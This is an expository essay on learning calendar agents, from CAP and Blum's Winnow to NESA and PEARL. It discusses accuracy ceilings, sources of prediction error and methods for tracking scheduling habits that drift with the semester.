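A single naive Bayes learner that kept everything it had learned averaged 52.0%, within about a point of CAP. Dynamic Weighted Majority averaged 54.9%. Its largest gain over the single learner was on start times, from 32.4% to 38.1%, and it made no difference on the day of the week. When it updated its set of experts only after every fiftieth meeting, it averaged 52.8%, losing about 70% of its overall gain.

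The newer method therefore did a little better than CAP, but worse than Blum's Weighted-Majority (57%) and much worse than his Winnow (63%). Kolter and Maloof attributed the shortfall to the experts rather than to how the program combined them. They found that pairs and triples of features suited the calendar better than all the features together, and naive Bayes uses all of them.

They also ran Blum's Weighted-Majority on a standard artificial test, learning a rule about coloured shapes that changes every 40 steps. Blum's program beat theirs on the rule "red and small", which a pair of features expresses exactly, but did considerably worse on "medium or large", which pairs express badly. This suggests that Blum's programs did well on the calendars partly because many scheduling habits combine two conditions, as in "a student who comes alone". They may not be the best choice for other kinds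 of behaviour.

Marcus Maloof returned to the topic with Stephen Bach in *Paired learners for concept drift* (2008). Their method uses only two learners, a stable one that makes the predictions and a reactive one that helps the program notice when habits have changed. They tested it on five problems, including one called meeting scheduling, which probably uses the same calendar. They reported that, over the five problems, the pair did as well as or better than methods that need more computation, including Dynamic Weighted Majority.

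Michael Pazzani, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Irvine, seems to have taken a different approach. The slides *Classification Problems* list background knowledge for predicting a meeting's room: the locations of Carnegie Mellon's offices and classes, and a set of "Pazzani Scheduling Rules". A program with that knowledge could make reasonable suggestions before it had seen many meetings, but somebody would have to write the rules, work that learning apprentices were meant to avoid. The slides don't give a score.

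Kolter and Maloof left out User B's calendar, although it was available. Their results therefore can't help explain why CAP predicted User B's rooms so poorly, or confirm the largest gain Blum reported.

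## Estimating how accurate such an agent could be

Blum's results show that CAP's averages of 53% for User A and 43% for User B were well short of what the two calendars allowed, but not how much further a program could go. The limit is the *accuracy ceiling*, the highest accuracy any predictor could reach from the information the agent can observe. Suppose the professor sees a single student ten times, with the same features each time, and books half an hour for eight of the visits and an hour for two. Nothing in the features separates the eight from the two, so a predictor can do no better than suggest half an hour every time, which is right 80% of the time. For a whole calendar, the ceiling is:

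ceiling = sum over situations of (share of meetings in the situation × share of the most common choice there)

A measured score gives only a lower bound on the best accuracy an agent could reach. With 34 features, Blum's Winnow got 53% of User A's start times right, so the best possible accuracy for that field is at least about 53%, give or take a point for chance, but it could be 55% or 90%.

The highest accuracy an agent could reach also depends on the information it has. Adding a feature can't lower this limit, because a predictor can ignore the feature. A real learner may still do worse with it, as the daily version of Winnow did on User B's calendar. If the program learns only at night, the limit can be lower because the program lacks the day's bookings.

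### A worked example

Suppose that 30% of the professor's meetings have start times that follow from the features, such as the weekly seminar, and that a predictor can get 95% of these right. For each of the other 70%, five times suit her equally well and she picks one at random. Any guess among the five is right 20% of the time, so the ceiling is:

0.30 × 95% + 0.70 × 20% = 28.5% + 14% = 42.5%

No predictor with the same information can do better than about 43%, however many examples it has. CAP's 34% for User A's start times would be about four fifths of that ceiling. The ceiling depends heavily on the number of equally good times. It would be 52% with three and about 36% with ten.

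The real calendars must have been more regular than this example, because Winnow correctly predicted 53% of User A's start times and 59% of User B's. If the example's other assumptions held, at least 44% of User A's meetings and 52% of User B's would have had predictable times.

### Five causes of error

A wrong prediction can come from a weak learner, too few recent examples, facts the agent has no record of, an arbitrary choice by the user, or a meeting unlike any before it. CAP's records provide some evidence about these causes, and a later study with far more calendars provides more. In *Learning User Preferences and Understanding Calendar Contexts for Event Scheduling*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2018) used 593,207 Google Calendar events from 859 people to train and test a neural network called NESA. For each new event, NESA chose one of the 168 hours in the week based on the event's title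 and length, the user's identity, and the events already entered for that week. It picked the exact hour 6.0% of the time.

Much of CAP's error came from its learning algorithm, not from a limit on what its information could predict. With the same records and features, Winnow raised the score for User B's locations from 33% to 71%. Kim and colleagues compared NESA with a stand-in for CAP's method, a thousand decision trees that voted, which picked the exact hour 3.5% of the time. That comparison is weaker evidence, because the trees received the week's other events only as a list of occupied hours, while NESA also had their titles.

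A good learner can still go wrong when it has few examples. Suppose the professor gives a certain kind of visitor half an hour 70% of the time and an hour otherwise. The best possible accuracy for those visits is 70%. A program that predicts the most common length among the last three visits averages only 61%, because sometimes two of the three were long. With five visits it averages 63%, and with fifteen, 68%. CAP used only the latest 180 meetings, so a kind of meeting that made up one in sixty of the professor's bookings would have supplied about three examples.

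More data removes this kind of error only if it reflects the same habits. Kim and colleagues had about 350 times as many events as User A's calendar, but only about 690 per person, compared with User A's 1,685. Other people's events could teach the network only what people in general do. A longer record of one person doesn't always help either, because old examples mislead the agent when habits change.

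An agent lacks some of the facts that determine a booking. If the professor holds group meetings in the seminar room whenever it is free, and it is free seven times out of ten, an agent without the room's bookings can't exceed 70% accuracy on those locations. An agent with the bookings could get nearly all of them right. None of the twelve features CAP used to predict location showed which rooms were free. Not knowing when the visitor is free limits accuracy on start times in the same way. The MIT agents could get users' free times from one another, so they had part of this information, at least for colleagues who also used the program.

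Sometimes the information exists but the program doesn't use it, just as CAP didn't use the rest of the user's day. When Kim and colleagues removed the part of NESA that processes the week's other events, the share of hours it got exactly right fell from 6.2% to 4.2%, the largest drop from removing any one part. A simpler network also lost the most accuracy without this information, which they thought it had been using to choose empty slots.

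Some facts don't appear in any record of past behaviour, so the agent has to ask about them. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test for agents that operate a phone on a user's behalf, gives the agent a dated history of the user's activity across several applications, such as a monthly transfer to savings. The agent can use this history to infer habits, but the test also includes "ask-only" requirements, which the agent can learn only by asking the user. For the professor's calendar, asking whether the seminar room is free could help the agent more than another year of bookings.

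An arbitrary choice differs from a hidden cause because there is no missing fact to find. If Tuesday at ten and Wednesday at two suit the professor equally well, she may not know herself why she chose Tuesday. But an arbitrary choice and a hidden cause look the same in the records. A group meeting held in the seminar room 70% of the time and elsewhere 30% of the time produces the same data whether the room was taken those other times or she just felt like a change.

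The last cause is the one-off meeting, such as a first visit from a funding agency. CAP had learned only from its own user's meetings, so it could do little more than apply a general rule. A program that has learned from other people's calendars has more evidence to use. Kim and colleagues tested NESA on 1,354 meetings of two or more people, in which 217 of the 260 users were new to it. It picked the exact hour 9.6% of the time. Two standard methods did so 0.3% and 0.4% of the time, less than the 0.6% expected from choosing at random among the 168 hours of the week. NESA could use the wording of a meeting's title, and for "Late Lunch in Downtown" it suggested late lunch hours. A new user is a somewhat different problem from a new kind of meeting, but both leave the program without a direct precedent.

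| Cause of error | Does it lower the ceiling? | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak learner | No | A better learner |
| Too few recent examples | No | More examples of the same habit |
| Facts the agent has no record of | Yes | More features, such as room bookings, or a question to the user |
| Arbitrary choice | Yes | Nothing, though a different way of scoring can stop counting it as error |
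| One-off meeting | Partly | General knowledge of how people schedule such meetings |

### Counting any suitable time as correct

In the worked example, exact matching marks the agent wrong in 80% of the irregular meetings, even if the times it suggests suit the professor perfectly. If any of the five good times counted as correct, an agent that had learned those times would score 28.5% + 70% = 98.5%.

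That assumes the visitor is free at all five times. Suppose instead that the visitor can make only two of them, and the professor picks one of those two at random. An agent without the visitor's calendar has a 40% chance of suggesting a time that suits both people. With the calendar, it can always suggest one of the two, and has a 50% chance of matching the professor's choice.

| Information the agent has | Exact match | Any time that suits both people |
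|---|---|---|
| The professor's habits only | 42.5% | 56.5% |
| Her habits and the visitor's free times | 63.5% | 98.5% |

Changing the scoring adds 14 points without the visitor's calendar and 35 points with it, because most of the "errors" that remain with the calendar are choices between equally good times.

Old records can't supply the second kind of score, because they show the time the user chose but not the other times she would have accepted. Kim and colleagues instead gave partial credit for closeness. They added 1 to the distance from the correct hour and divided 1 by the result, so a suggestion an hour late earned half a point, as did the right hour on the following day. NESA averaged 0.29 on this measure, against 0.25 for the decision trees. Closeness is a rough substitute for suitability, because a nearby hour may clash with a class the user teaches, while the same hour two days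 later may be fine.

An agent can also get around this problem by suggesting several hours instead of one. The correct hour was among NESA's five best guesses 21.6% of the time, more than three times its score for a single guess. In the worked example, five suggestions would include the professor's choice almost every time. NESA's much lower score means that either real users have many more than five reasonable hours for a typical event, or NESA had not learned which hours were reasonable.

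Live use also makes arbitrary choices less of a problem. If the professor has no preference among five times and the agent puts one of them in the form, she has no reason to change it. An agent's suggestions could therefore match her final bookings at a rate above the ceiling for predicting choices she makes unprompted.

### Why the four fields differ

Winnow with 34 features gave the highest lower bound on achievable accuracy for every field. Some of Blum's other versions tied with it, but only in predicting the day of User A's meetings.

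| Field | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 76% | 72% |
| Duration | 74% | 75% |
| Start time | 53% | 59% |
| Day of the week | 57% | 48% |

The number of plausible answers explains part of the pattern. If the agent in the worked example predicts the meeting's length instead of its start time, and the professor picks at random between half an hour and an hour in the irregular 70%, the ceiling is 28.5% + 35% = 63.5%, against 42.5% for the start time. Her habits are no more regular, but a guess between two lengths is right more often than a guess among five start times.

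Duration and location also depend mainly on things that CAP's features describe, such as the kind of meeting. Some of the remaining location errors probably occurred because a room was taken, and others because the user chose a room they had never booked before, but nobody has counted them.

Start time and day of the week also depend on when people are free, which CAP's features leave out, and several answers may be equally good. Better information would probably help most with these two fields. Still, CAP's very low scores for start time were partly due to its learner. Start time was CAP's hardest field on both calendars, but with the better learner, day of the week became the hardest field for User B.

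The floors for start times may be slightly too high. Kolter and Maloof list whether a meeting takes place at lunchtime among the calendar's 34 features. If Blum's program had that feature when it predicted start times, and nobody had asked for a lunch meeting in advance, the feature revealed part of the answer. Winnow scored 51% and 58% with the features CAP had selected for start times, so the effect is small unless those included the lunchtime feature.

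Several methods can get the same score without having reached the ceiling. All five of Blum's versions of Winnow and Weighted-Majority scored 56% or 57% on the day of User A's meetings, whether they used the small or the large set of features and whether they combined two or three at a time. That suggests a limit, but the programs were closely related, and each small predictor used only the last five outcomes. In Kim and colleagues' results, three quite different methods all picked the exact hour between 4.4% and 4.5% of the time, but NESA reached 6.0%. Part of its advantage was the extra detail in its input, so the three may have been close to the ceiling for the information they had.

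### Larger calendars and language models

NESA's 6.0% can't be compared directly with CAP's 34% for start times, because NESA had to predict the day and hour together, while CAP could use the day when it predicted the start time. If CAP's 34% also held for the meetings whose day it got right, it would have predicted both the day and the time correctly for about 17% of User A's meetings.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in whose calendars were used and what information each system had. Mitchell's calendar was full of regular academic events, and CAP had features for the type of meeting and the visitor's position. The Google calendars contained workouts, homework and dinners, and many abbreviations that only their owners understood. For each prediction, NESA received only the events already entered for the same week. It had no direct access to the time of last week's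 seminar, which is the most useful single fact for predicting the time of this week's. A larger collection of calendars therefore did not produce a higher score.

Outsiders also cannot use that collection to estimate an upper limit on accuracy, because the laboratory withheld the data for privacy reasons, according to the model's code page, dmis-lab's *NESA* (2017). The laboratory instead supplies a program for preparing one's own Google calendar. That program divides the week into 336 half-hour slots, twice as many as in the published tests. Shorter slots make an exact match harder, so the limit would be lower even for the same user with the same habits.

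Recent work with language models has the opposite weakness, because researchers can publish the data but have made up the users. *PEARL* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could choose between clashing meetings as a particular person would. It used ten invented people in two organisations, each with hidden priorities such as putting deadlines first. In each of 104 rounds, the model chose one of five clashing events and was then told whether it was right.

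| Method | Right choices over 104 rounds |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 20% |
| Qwen3-4B, a small open model, without further training | 55% |
| GPT-5 | 65% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on examples of correct choices | 73% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained by trial and reward to keep notes on the user's priorities | 88% |

GPT-5's error rate fell by only about 9% between the first and last quarters of the simulated year, so it learned little from its earlier mistakes. The best trained version cut its error rate by 76%. Newer models have replaced GPT-5 since these tests and may do better.

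The test was designed so that a very high score is possible. Every clash has one correct answer that follows from the person's priorities, and human checkers removed cases that seemed implausible or inconsistent. The 35% of choices that GPT-5 got wrong were therefore mostly avoidable. But removing inconsistent cases also removes much of what lowers accuracy on a real calendar. Li and colleagues acknowledge that real decisions can depend on mood, fatigue, stress, relations between colleagues or an urgent task, none of which appear in a calendar entry. The 88% measures how well a program can discover fixed priorities, not how accurate it would be in a real professor's week. It may also be partly due to training on data from the same generator that produced the test.

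### Estimating a ceiling from the records

Blum, Kim and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all compare methods, but none estimates the highest possible score. The calendars that Mitchell's group released would allow a rough estimate without a learning program. One could find pairs of meetings with identical features and calculate the share of pairs, *a*, in which the user made the same choice both times. The highest possible score for meetings of that kind lies between *a* and the square root of *a*.

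This is because, if the user's choices in a situation have shares p₁, p₂ and so on, two bookings agree with probability p₁² + p₂² + .... That sum is at most the largest share, which is the ceiling for the situation, and at least the square of the largest share. In the worked example, two bookings agree about 90% of the time for the regular meetings (0.95²) and 20% of the time for the others, or 41% overall. The method would therefore put the ceiling between 41% and 64% (the square root of 41%), and the true figure is 42.5%.

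The range is wide, and the choice of pairs can shift it. Two bookings that a secretary typed in one sitting will agree more often than the user's habits justify, while bookings a year apart may disagree because the habit has changed. One-off meetings have no matching meeting to pair with, so the estimate would cover only the more regular part of the calendar. Few meetings would match on all 34 features. The smaller feature sets would give more pairs, but only for estimating the lower accuracy ceiling that comes with fewer features.

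## Keeping up when habits change with the semester

Few scheduling habits at a university last two years, but a ceiling calculated from two years of bookings treats them as constant. Courses begin and end, seminars move to another day, and a professor who has just taken on a large class has less time for visitors. An agent therefore has to replace part of what it has learned every few months, while it is still collecting examples.

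### Accuracy at the turn of the semester

Mitchell and his colleagues found that CAP performed worst in January, June and September, around the semester boundaries, and that its accuracy usually recovered afterwards. When Blum plotted the accuracy of a different learner, Winnow, at predicting the location of User A's meetings, the larger dips also fell roughly at semester boundaries. Kolter and Maloof plotted accuracy on all four fields for two more learners and also found sharp drops, which they explained by Blum's observation. Each point on their graphs averages the previous 100 predictions, or about six weeks of User A's meetings, so a two-week slump would look longer and shallower than it was.

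The drops appear with decision trees, Winnow and naive Bayes, so they probably come from the calendar and not from one way of learning.

The day-of-week records also show a sign of change. CAP's developers had suggested which of these meetings to use for training and which for testing. A researcher who examined the two files saw concept drift and thought the test meetings came from a different population, and two of the developers confirmed it. A program's test score on this split therefore partly reflects how much the calendar changed between the two files.

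Accuracy can dip at a semester boundary without concept drift, because the mix of meetings also changes in January. A new seminar series has no earlier examples in the calendar, so an agent will get its first meetings wrong even if the user's older habits haven't changed. Blum's account covers changes in habits, such as when a group meeting moves to another time or the user behaves differently because of a new class. New meetings and changed habits probably occur together, and the accuracy graphs can't separate their effects.

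### How long a habit has to last

Mitchell and his colleagues wrote that for an agent like CAP to work, its *learning time constant*, the time it needs to collect enough examples to learn reliably, has to be shorter than the *task time constant*, how long the user's habits stay stable. They put the learning time constant at a month or two and the task time constant at about four months, the length of a semester.

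CAP met the condition, but only narrowly. If learning takes one month of a four-month semester, the agent is up to date for three quarters of the semester. If it takes two months, the agent is up to date for half. Suppose, using made-up figures, that 65% of its suggestions are correct once it has learned the semester's habits and 40% are correct before that. It would then average 59% with one month of learning and 52.5% with two.

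Learning depends on the number of examples, so it takes longer for people with fewer meetings. CAP's training window, the latest 180 meetings, also covers a longer period for them. Blum reports that User A's 1,685 meetings span two years but gives no period for User B's 554, so the figures for User B below are inferred from the size of the data.

| | User A | User B, if the records cover one year | User B, if they cover two years |
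|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings a week | 16 | 11 | 5 |
| Time covered by 180 meetings | 2½ months | 4 months | 8 months |
| Time after a change until new meetings fill half the window | 5½ weeks | 8½ weeks | 17 weeks |

If User B's records cover a year, the window spans a whole semester, so it would not contain only meetings from the current semester until that semester was over. This may be one reason CAP predicted User B's rooms so badly, while Winnow did much better from the same records.

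Theorists had been working on a similar condition. Widmer and Kubat (1994), in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, reviewed their results. Without any limit on how a habit can change, no program can follow it. For example, if the right answer switches at random between "always yes" and "always no" after every example, the past is useless. Kuh and colleagues asked instead how often a concept may change, and found that it has to stay stable for some minimum number of examples on average. Their analysis uses a fixed window of at least

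(8 × d ÷ ε) × log(13 ÷ ε)

examples. Here ε is the error rate that the user will tolerate, and d is the learner's VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns it can fit. For an error rate of 10%, the window needs more than 350 examples even when d is 1. User A had about 280 meetings in a four-month semester.

That figure is for a worst-case guarantee, and CAP learned useful rules from far fewer meetings. But the formula and Mitchell's condition both imply that habits need to last longer when the user wants fewer errors or the learner can fit more complicated habits.

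### One window for everything

Widmer and Kubat explain that a narrow training window holds too few examples for a stable description, while a wide one slows the reaction to change. In Kolter and Maloof's test with coloured shapes, leftover examples of the first rule kept a program with a fixed window from adjusting quickly when the second rule began. A shorter window improved its accuracy on the second rule but lowered it on the third.

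Blum objected that CAP's window both forgets rare but useful events and adapts too slowly to small changes. Suppose a weekly seminar moves from Monday to Friday in January. User A's window holds about eleven of these seminars. If no feature separates the new ones from the old, the best guess is the most common day, so CAP would suggest Monday until the Fridays outnumber the Mondays, making six wrong suggestions in six weeks. With User B's four-month window, it would make nine. A committee meeting held twice a year would drop out of User A's window long before the next one.

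In *Tracking Changing User Interests through Prior-Leaning of Context*, Ivan Koychev ran ID3, the method CAP used to grow its trees, on all of User A's past meetings. He retrained the program after every ten meetings and had it predict the next ten. He also looked for the window size that worked best for each field.

| Field | CAP, latest 180 meetings | ID3, all past meetings | Best window | Time it covers |
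|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 64% | 58% | 200 meetings | 3 months |
| Duration | 63% | 71% | 350 meetings | 5 months |
| Start time | 34% | 39% | 350 meetings | 5 months |
| Day of the week | 50% | 52% | 400 meetings | 6 months |
| Average | 53% | 55% | | |

Koychev's program, run without forgetting, did slightly better on average than CAP, even though CAP could update its rules every night and Koychev's program only about every four days. CAP was ahead only on location. Koychev found this "slightly surprising" and suggested that details such as the method of pruning might be responsible, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the window. He reports a more direct comparison within his own program, where a time window alone, even one that changed size, did not improve accuracy because the user's preferences alternated very often and by a large amount.

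For three of the four fields, the best window was longer than a semester. A window that long always includes some meetings from before the last timetable change, so having more examples must have helped more than including old ones hurt. Old meetings seem to have done the most harm in predicting location, where the best window was close to CAP's 180.

### Deleting old cases or letting them fade

The MIT agent had no rules to revise, but its memory could go out of date in the same way. Kozierok and Maes did not say how many cases the agent would store before deleting the oldest. At five invitations a week, a memory of 100 cases takes 20 weeks to fill, so even a memory that small would usually still hold cases from the previous semester.

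Old cases can outnumber the new ones among the five nearest, and they also distort the weights of the features. Suppose the professor has accepted all twelve invitations from a colleague of a certain importance and then, after her timetable changes, declines the next six. In Payne and colleagues' version of the calculation, the weight of that feature falls from 1 to (12/18)² + (6/18)² = 0.56. The colleague's importance may still determine her answer completely, but the agent would now give it about half as much influence.

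As future work, Kozierok and Maes proposed testing whether a gradual decay of old actions would work better than a sharp cut-off. The simplest way to do this in the MIT agent would be to multiply each case's contribution to the score by a weight that shrinks with age. In the earlier example, the professor accepted in cases at distances 2, 4 and 5 and declined at distances 3 and 6, so "accept" won by 0.95 to 0.50. If the refusals are recent and weighted 1.5, and the acceptances are old and weighted 0.6, "decline" wins by 0.75 to 0.57.

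Koychev (2007), in *Experiments with Two Approaches for Tracking Drifting Concepts*, ran the comparison that the MIT researchers had proposed, though with other data. He gave each example in a window of n a weight that falls in a straight line from the newest to the oldest:

weight = 1 + k − 2k × (i − 1) ÷ (n − 1)

The newest example has i = 1, and k, between 0 and 1, sets how steeply the weights decline. With k = 0, every example counts equally, as in an ordinary window. Suppose the two most recent student visits lasted an hour and the three before them half an hour. An ordinary window of these five visits predicts half an hour. With k = 0.8, the weights are 1.8, 1.4, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2, so the prediction becomes an hour, by 3.2 to 1.8. For the seminar that moved to Friday, the steepest decay would reduce the wrong suggestions from six to four.

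Koychev tried decay with three learning methods, including nearest neighbours, the family the MIT method belongs to. On three of his four datasets, decay beat the plain window with all three methods. On the fourth, a spam-filtering task, decay made the nearest-neighbour method worse and did not help the others.

He then compared decay with a program that adjusts the length of its own window. The program checks whether accuracy on the newest batch of examples is significantly lower than before. If it is, the program searches for the window length that would have predicted that batch best. The self-adjusting window beat decay in eleven of the twelve comparisons and tied in the other. Combining the two usually brought no further gain.

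None of the four datasets records one person's decisions over time. One is the coloured-shapes test. Koychev made the other three drift by sorting them, for instance by putting bank customers in order of age and then hiding the age. Sorting produces a single change in one direction, whereas a professor may return each autumn to the previous autumn's habits. Koychev had earlier found that even an adjustable window did not help on Mitchell's calendar, which is a reason to doubt that the later results would carry over to calendars.

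### Old rules with good records

CAP also kept old rules on its ranked list for as long as they could compete with the new ones. This partly made up for the loss of old meetings from the window, because the rule for a rare meeting could remain after the meeting itself was gone. The problem is that CAP used a rule's lifetime record to decide whether it could still compete.

CAP's rule for graduate students, which put their meetings in room Weh5309, was right 56 times out of 59. If the professor moved to another office and the next ten student meetings took place there, the rule would fail ten times in a row, but its record would still be 56 out of 69, or 81%. It would still outrank a rule that had been right three times out of four.

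A rule for the new room is also slow to take over, because the tree can't produce it until the new room is more common than the old one among the student meetings it learns from. Suppose the rule appears after the ten failures and gets four out of seven right on test meetings that still include some from the old office. If CAP ranks rules by plain percentage, the new rule needs six more student visits to overtake the old one, with 10 out of 13 right against 56 out of 75. By then CAP has suggested the wrong room sixteen times.

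The real program may have reacted sooner. Koychev describes CAP as removing rules from its list when they did poorly on the test meetings, and a test on recent meetings would expose the old rule faster than its lifetime record does.

A better record would count only recent uses, or give them more weight. The rule for Weh5309 has been wrong in all of its last ten uses, so counting only those would give it a score of 0%. If the program instead multiplied the weight of all earlier uses by 0.9 after each new one, the rule's score would drop from about 95% to 33%. Even three failures in a row should raise suspicion. If a rule fails three times in 59 and its failures are independent, the chance that it fails on three given uses in a row is about one in 7,600.

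Researchers have since turned this reasoning into automatic tests. Koychev's 2007 paper describes one by Gama and colleagues, which gives a warning when errors rise two standard deviations above their earlier level and an alarm at three. By a rough calculation, the rule in the example would trigger a warning after four failures and an alarm after six, when its lifetime record would still be 86%. After an alarm, the program keeps only the examples seen since the warning. Koychev objected that the test can be slow to react and that the discarded examples are sometimes still useful.

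### A short memory for each habit

Each specialist in Blum's Winnow kept its own last five outcomes, so his programs had no common window. When the weekly AI seminar moves from Monday to Friday, its specialist switches after three mistakes, because three of the five days it remembers are then Fridays. Five seminars cover five weeks, while five visits to the dean may cover two years, and those visits stay in memory however many other meetings the professor books.

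Blum chose this design over an older "balanced" form of Winnow partly because he expected it to adapt after far fewer mistakes. The older form would give each specialist a separate weight for every possible outcome, so changing a prediction from Monday to Friday would require lowering the Monday weight and raising the Friday one.

Three mistakes on one seminar are few, but many meetings can move at once when the semester changes. If ten of User A's weekly meetings move to a different day in January, the program makes thirty wrong suggestions in the first three weeks, out of about 49 meetings. That would produce a dip like those in Blum's graph. Each mistake also halves a specialist's weight, so after switching to Friday, the seminar's specialist has an eighth of its former weight, and other specialists may outvote it for a while.

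The design also adapts slowly when events are rare. A specialist for a committee that meets twice a year takes three meetings, or about a year and a half, to learn that the committee has moved to another room. Relying on only five examples also lowers accuracy somewhat when the user's choices vary, even if nothing has changed.

Blum found that Weighted-Majority could discard its weakest pairs of features without losing accuracy, as long as the cutoff was cautious. If a new semester had made different features important, the program would have needed some of the discarded pairs, and its accuracy would have fallen. Blum concluded that the most important features stayed the same, while what the user did in response to them changed. For example, a seminar's name is a good guide to its day and room in every semester, even if the day and room are new each time.

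The evidence is indirect because the program kept many overlapping pairs, so another pair could have filled in for a discarded one. The detailed results also come from one professor who kept the same job throughout, and a new job might well change which features matter.

Still, the finding shows a weakness in CAP's rules. A rule such as "if it is the AI seminar, then Monday" has a condition that remains useful and a conclusion that goes out of date. When the seminar moves, CAP has to learn the whole rule again from the window. A specialist keeps its conditions and needs only three examples to replace the conclusion.

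### Habits that come back

Widmer and Kubat called the cause of such changes a *hidden context*, meaning a circumstance that affects the right answer but is not among the features. Their examples include rules for predicting the weather, which can vary radically with the season. They proposed that a program facing a hidden context keep a window of trusted examples, store old descriptions in case an earlier context returns, and monitor its performance to control both. The journal *Machine Learning* published a version of their paper in 1996.

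Their program FLORA2 adjusts the size of the window. It shortens the window by 20% when its recent accuracy is low and falling, or when its description of the examples suddenly becomes much more complicated, since either may be a sign of change. Four such cuts in a row would reduce a window of 180 examples to 74. FLORA2 keeps the window fixed when the description is stable, and otherwise lets it grow. FLORA3 also stores old descriptions, and when there are signs of change it checks whether one of them fits better than the current one. Both programs learn yes-or-no concepts, and someone has to set their thresholds for each task.

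A professor's habits could well come back, since universities repeat many arrangements from one autumn to the next. Koychev's 2002 paper uses this possibility with examples instead of stored rules. His program works in three steps:

1. It learns a tree from a window of recent meetings.
2. It uses the tree to predict older meetings. An old meeting qualifies if the tree gets at least three right in the group of five made up of that meeting, the two before it and the two after it.
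3. It learns a new tree from the meetings it has selected.

In the professor's second autumn, her recent meetings might show that she sees students on Thursdays. The program would then go back to her meetings from the previous autumn, when the same was true, and ignore those from the spring, when she saw students on Tuesdays.

On User A's calendar, this method averaged 65% accuracy, compared with 55% for the same learner using every past meeting. It was right 67% of the time for location, 79% for duration, 48% for start time and 66% for day of the week. Blum's Winnow had the same average with its large set of features. The score for day of the week is 9 points above Winnow's, so Blum's programs, which had similar scores on that field, had not reached the highest accuracy possible, unless Koychev's features revealed part of the answer.

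They may have. His list of features includes the day and length of the next meeting with the same people, which an agent has only if that meeting is already in the calendar. He also chose the window sizes using the same data.

Even if the gain is real, returning habits may not fully explain it. The selection step also discards stretches of the calendar that fit no clear pattern, and removing exceptions can improve a decision tree even when no old habit has returned. On the coloured-shapes test, however, Koychev's program did improve when he repeated the sequence of rules, from 85.3% the first time to 87.1% the third, while FLORA3 fell from 85.9% to 83.5%.

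Concept drift is now a recognised subject in machine learning, and its methods still combine parts of Widmer and Kubat's method in different ways. Another common approach is to keep several learners and adjust the weight of their votes. Kolter and Maloof worked through a case in which twenty learners had been trained on an old habit and the program added a new learner every 500 examples. If every learner has an equal vote, the program has to replace at least half of them, which takes 5,000 examples. If it halves the weight of learners that make mistakes, three new learners can outvote the old twenty after 1,500 examples, because the old ones then have a combined weight of 2.5.

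Each method has a setting, such as the length of a window, the steepness of decay or the threshold for an alarm, that suits some kinds of change better than others. Koychev ended his 2007 paper by calling for controlled experiments on which method suits which pattern of change, such as frequent or rare, abrupt or gradual. Real records are poorly suited to such experiments because the dates of the changes are usually unknown, as Kolter and Maloof noted about a long record of electricity prices. A university calendar is unusual because anyone can look up when the semesters began.

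### Shortening the wait

An agent can also rely less on forgetting if it learns longer-lasting habits, gets examples faster, or finds out about changes from the user.

More abstract rules tend to last longer. "A regular meeting is on the same day as last time" still works after "the AI seminar is on Monday" expires with the semester. After the seminar moves to Friday, an agent using the abstract rule makes one wrong suggestion instead of three or six. CAP's data contained some of the information this rule needs. Koychev's list includes the day and length of the last meeting with the same people, and their most common meeting time over the last 60 days. A decision tree can't express "same as last time" in one rule, but it can learn a branch for each day. A branch learned from one weekly meeting also applies to other weekly meetings.

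The list has no matching feature for the last location. That may explain why location was the only field on which CAP beat the learner that forgot nothing. For the other fields, the features could reflect a change, so old meetings remained good examples. For location, the program could follow a change only by forgetting the old rooms. This is a guess from the list of features, and nobody seems to have tested it.

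Agents can gather examples faster by pooling data from several users. If ten professors attend the same seminar and their agents share records, the first few corrections in January could fix the suggestions for everyone else that week. The MIT group's mail agents already helped one another in this way. But pooling doesn't help with individual habits, which are largely what a calendar agent is meant to learn. Other professors' calendars don't show which afternoon this professor will keep for her students. Their old records also become outdated in the same week as hers.

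The agent can learn of a change fastest from the user, and Kozierok and Maes planned to let users warn it when their habits were about to change. At the start of a semester, the professor could tell the agent to ignore the hours she has been choosing but keep treating her director's invitations as important. Kozierok and Maes did not work out what the agent would then do with its memory. It could delete the cases in which the hour decided her reply, or give less weight to the features that describe the time.

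This takes the user a few seconds and can prevent weeks of wrong suggestions, but like hand-written rules, it depends on the user remembering to do it. An agent that had the semester dates could handle the predictable changes without asking anybody, by relying less on its older cases every January and September. The user would then need to report only changes that no calendar contains, such as a move to a new office.

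## Relying on observed behaviour that will change

Forgetting old examples keeps an agent's record of the user's behaviour up to date but doesn't explain the behaviour. Suppose the professor teaches every morning in the autumn and sees her students in the afternoon. In the spring her class moves to the afternoon, and she starts seeing students in the morning. The autumn examples were accurate, but they didn't show whether she preferred afternoons or had no other time.

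### Habits and preferences

People's habits can differ from what they would choose if several options were open. In *Hierarchical Concept Learning for Personal Calendar Agents*, written in 2000 or later, Lin and Hsu of National Taiwan University objected that Calendar Apprentice and the MIT agent learned from scheduled times, which are a compromise between the user's wishes and other people's calendars. In their example, a user likes to meet John in the afternoon, and several of these meetings happen to fall on a Wednesday. The agent learns that the user prefers Wednesday afternoons, and could find the broader preference only after seeing meetings at many other times.

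The objection fits CAP better than the MIT agent, whose features covered clashes and the rest of the week. It also matters less when the agent only has to fill in a form and the professor's timetable stays the same, because her habit is then more useful to learn than her preference. An agent that had learned only that she liked mornings would have suggested a morning all autumn and been wrong every time.

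When circumstances change in January, the rule "students come in the afternoon" fails, but "students come in the morning if she is free, and otherwise in the afternoon" holds in both semesters. Some of what looks like concept drift is therefore a stable preference that the agent describes with too few features.

An ordinary autumn week fits both rules equally well. If the university cancels one morning class and the professor meets a student in the free hour, only that booking can distinguish the rules. A program that counts every booking once gives it the same weight as each of the thirty afternoon meetings around it.

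### Weighing a choice by the alternatives

Jean Oh and Stephen Smith at Carnegie Mellon tried to correct for the circumstances of each choice. Oh and Smith (2005), in *Calendar Assistants That Learn Preferences*, split the problem into single preferences, such as the hours a user likes, and the trade-offs between them. For the hours, their agent collected votes for each time of day. When the user proposed a time, the vote counted as

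1 − (occupied slots ÷ total slots)

so a proposal made when 10 of 40 slots were taken added 0.75, and one made when 36 were taken added only 0.10. A user with an almost full calendar takes what is left. Refusing a time that was free counted as a full vote against it. The agent also gave more weight to times agreed with lower-ranked colleagues, on the assumption that they were the ones who gave way.

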